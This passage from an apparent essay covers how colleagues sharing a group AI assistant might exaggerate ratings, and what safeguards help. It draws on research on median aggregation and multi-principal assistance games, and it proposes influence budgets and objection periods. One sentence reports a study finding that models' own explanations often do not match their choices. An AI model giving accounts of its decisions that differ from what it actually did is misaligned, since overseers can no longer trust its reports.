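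The protection is weaker when the assistant picks the draft with the highest median. If Ben's honest ratings were 7 for X and 8 for Y, X would win with a median of 7 to Y's 6, but Ben could make Y win by rating X a 5 instead. Using medians also discards how extreme an honest rating is, so Cy's 1 for X has no more effect than an 8 would.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that learns each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of a response, and allows for uncertainty by assuming the worst plausible case. If the features can vary independently, nobody can gain much by lying, and the result approaches the best possible one as the number of raters and labels grows. A channel with three people has too few raters to benefit much from that guarantee.

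### When honesty is the best strategy

People have less reason to mislead an assistant that learns from what they do in their own work. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) models this with a robot that serves several people and tries to maximize the sum of their payoffs without knowing what those payoffs are. In one version, a bandit game (named after slot machines), each lever has a different value for each person. People know their own values, but the robot sees only which levers they pull. The people first pull levers and keep the payoffs, and then the robot pulls one for everybody.

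Suppose the levers are three ways to tell customers about a fault: phone them first, email a warning first, or send the full note at once. Cy values these at 0.6, 0.4 and 0. In an ordinary vote, Ana chooses the note and Ben the warning. If Cy votes honestly for the phone call, a random draw breaks the three-way tie, and Cy gets $(0.6 + 0.4 + 0)/3 \approx 0.33$ on average. If Cy votes for the warning, it wins and Cy gets 0.4, so Cy does better by voting dishonestly.

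If each colleague must first use the method they choose with a customer of their own, Cy does better by being honest. By pretending to prefer the warning, Cy would lose 0.2 with that customer and gain only 0.07 in the shared decision.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a follow-up subtitled *Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, generalized the argument. In a simplified form, person $i$ tries to maximize

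$$\beta R_i(\text{own choice}) + \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(\text{robot's choice})\big],$$

where $R_i$ is the payoff and $\beta$ is how much the person's own work matters compared with the robot's action. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest gap between anyone's best and next-best option, and $M$ the largest possible payoff. A lie then costs at least $\beta\gamma$ and gains at most $M$. Honest behavior is everyone's best strategy if

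$$\beta > \frac{M}{\gamma}.$$

Fickinger and colleagues call a situation sufficiently collegial when people earn enough of their payoff through their own actions for this to hold. If the largest payoff is 0.6 and the smallest gap is 0.2, $\beta$ must exceed 3. Smaller values still help. When three people vote on three options, a person could gain by lying for one third of their possible payoffs if $\beta$ is 0, and for one ninth if it is 1.

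The condition can be hard to meet, though. If someone is almost indifferent between their two best options, $\gamma$ is tiny and $\beta$ has to be very large. In the paper's simulated grid world, the person with a reason to mislead the robot became honest only when $\beta$ was above 100.

Honest choices may also reveal too little about how much people value each option. If two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the second option has the highest total, but neither person would ever choose it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting people benefit from each option only the first time they choose it, so that they also reveal their second and third choices.

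Emoji reactions don't meet the condition. A thumbs-up takes one click and changes nothing in Ana's own work, so $\beta$ is close to zero. Reputation deters some misuse when colleagues can see who clicked. Fickinger and colleagues argue that Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters taught to make racist remarks in 2016, would have been safe if it had learned from people's work accounts. But reputation discourages only what colleagues disapprove of, so it wouldn't stop Cy from exaggerating politely. It might also lead Cy to approve of a draft just because Ana requested it.

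Using a draft resembles the bandit game more than clicking on it does. If Cy shows approval by sending the assistant's wording to Cy's own customers, faking that approval could hurt Cy. This evidence is available only for drafts that people can use separately, so it helps more with style than with a shared decision about timing.

These results show when people can benefit from lying, but not how often colleagues would do it. Someone who doesn't know that a thumbs-up trains the assistant has no reason to fake one. Colleagues might start faking them if the company announces that reactions determine what the assistant does.

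### Practical safeguards

Asking the group which rule to use is the easiest safeguard to add, since one instruction was enough to make the models in Du's audit explain the alternatives and ask. But after the group has seen X and Y, Ana and Ben know that the additive rule favors them, and Cy knows that the least-misery rule favors Cy, so a vote on the rule is effectively a vote on the drafts. It would be better to ask before showing the drafts, once for each kind of decision.

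The assistant should also show which rule produced a decision. The program that applied the rule should write this statement, because Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile found that models' own explanations often don't match their choices. However, openness may make manipulation easier. Conitzer and colleagues note that people may have less incentive to vote strategically if they don't know the rule or one another's preferences, but warn that nobody can count on this ignorance. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rule and hide the ratings until everyone has submitted theirs.

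Another safeguard is to limit each person's total influence across decisions. Angell and Huseby discuss a proposal by Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power, to divide among decisions as they like. In the channel, each colleague might get 100 points a month. Cy could use 60 on the customer note but would have 40 left for everything else. This discourages constant exaggeration, but it also penalizes someone who has a lot at stake in many decisions. Angell and Huseby reject the proposal because they think a person's say in one decision shouldn't depend on their say in others.

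In *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-Making*, Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl propose giving each person an equal allowance for the loss they impose on everyone else. By the honest ratings, Ana and Ben lose 7 points if the assistant chooses Y to suit Cy, and that loss would count against Cy's allowance. But the software would have to measure the loss, and Ana and Ben could inflate it by exaggerating their ratings.

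Letting members contest a decision depends less on numbers. The assistant could say it will send X in an hour and ask for objections. Cy could then explain that the customer is about to cancel, and Ana might change her mind. An unlimited right to object would amount to a veto, so an objection should only pause the note and pass the decision to a named person, who must explain their choice.

An objection comes too late once the customer has the note, or once the developer has trained the assistant on exaggerated ratings.
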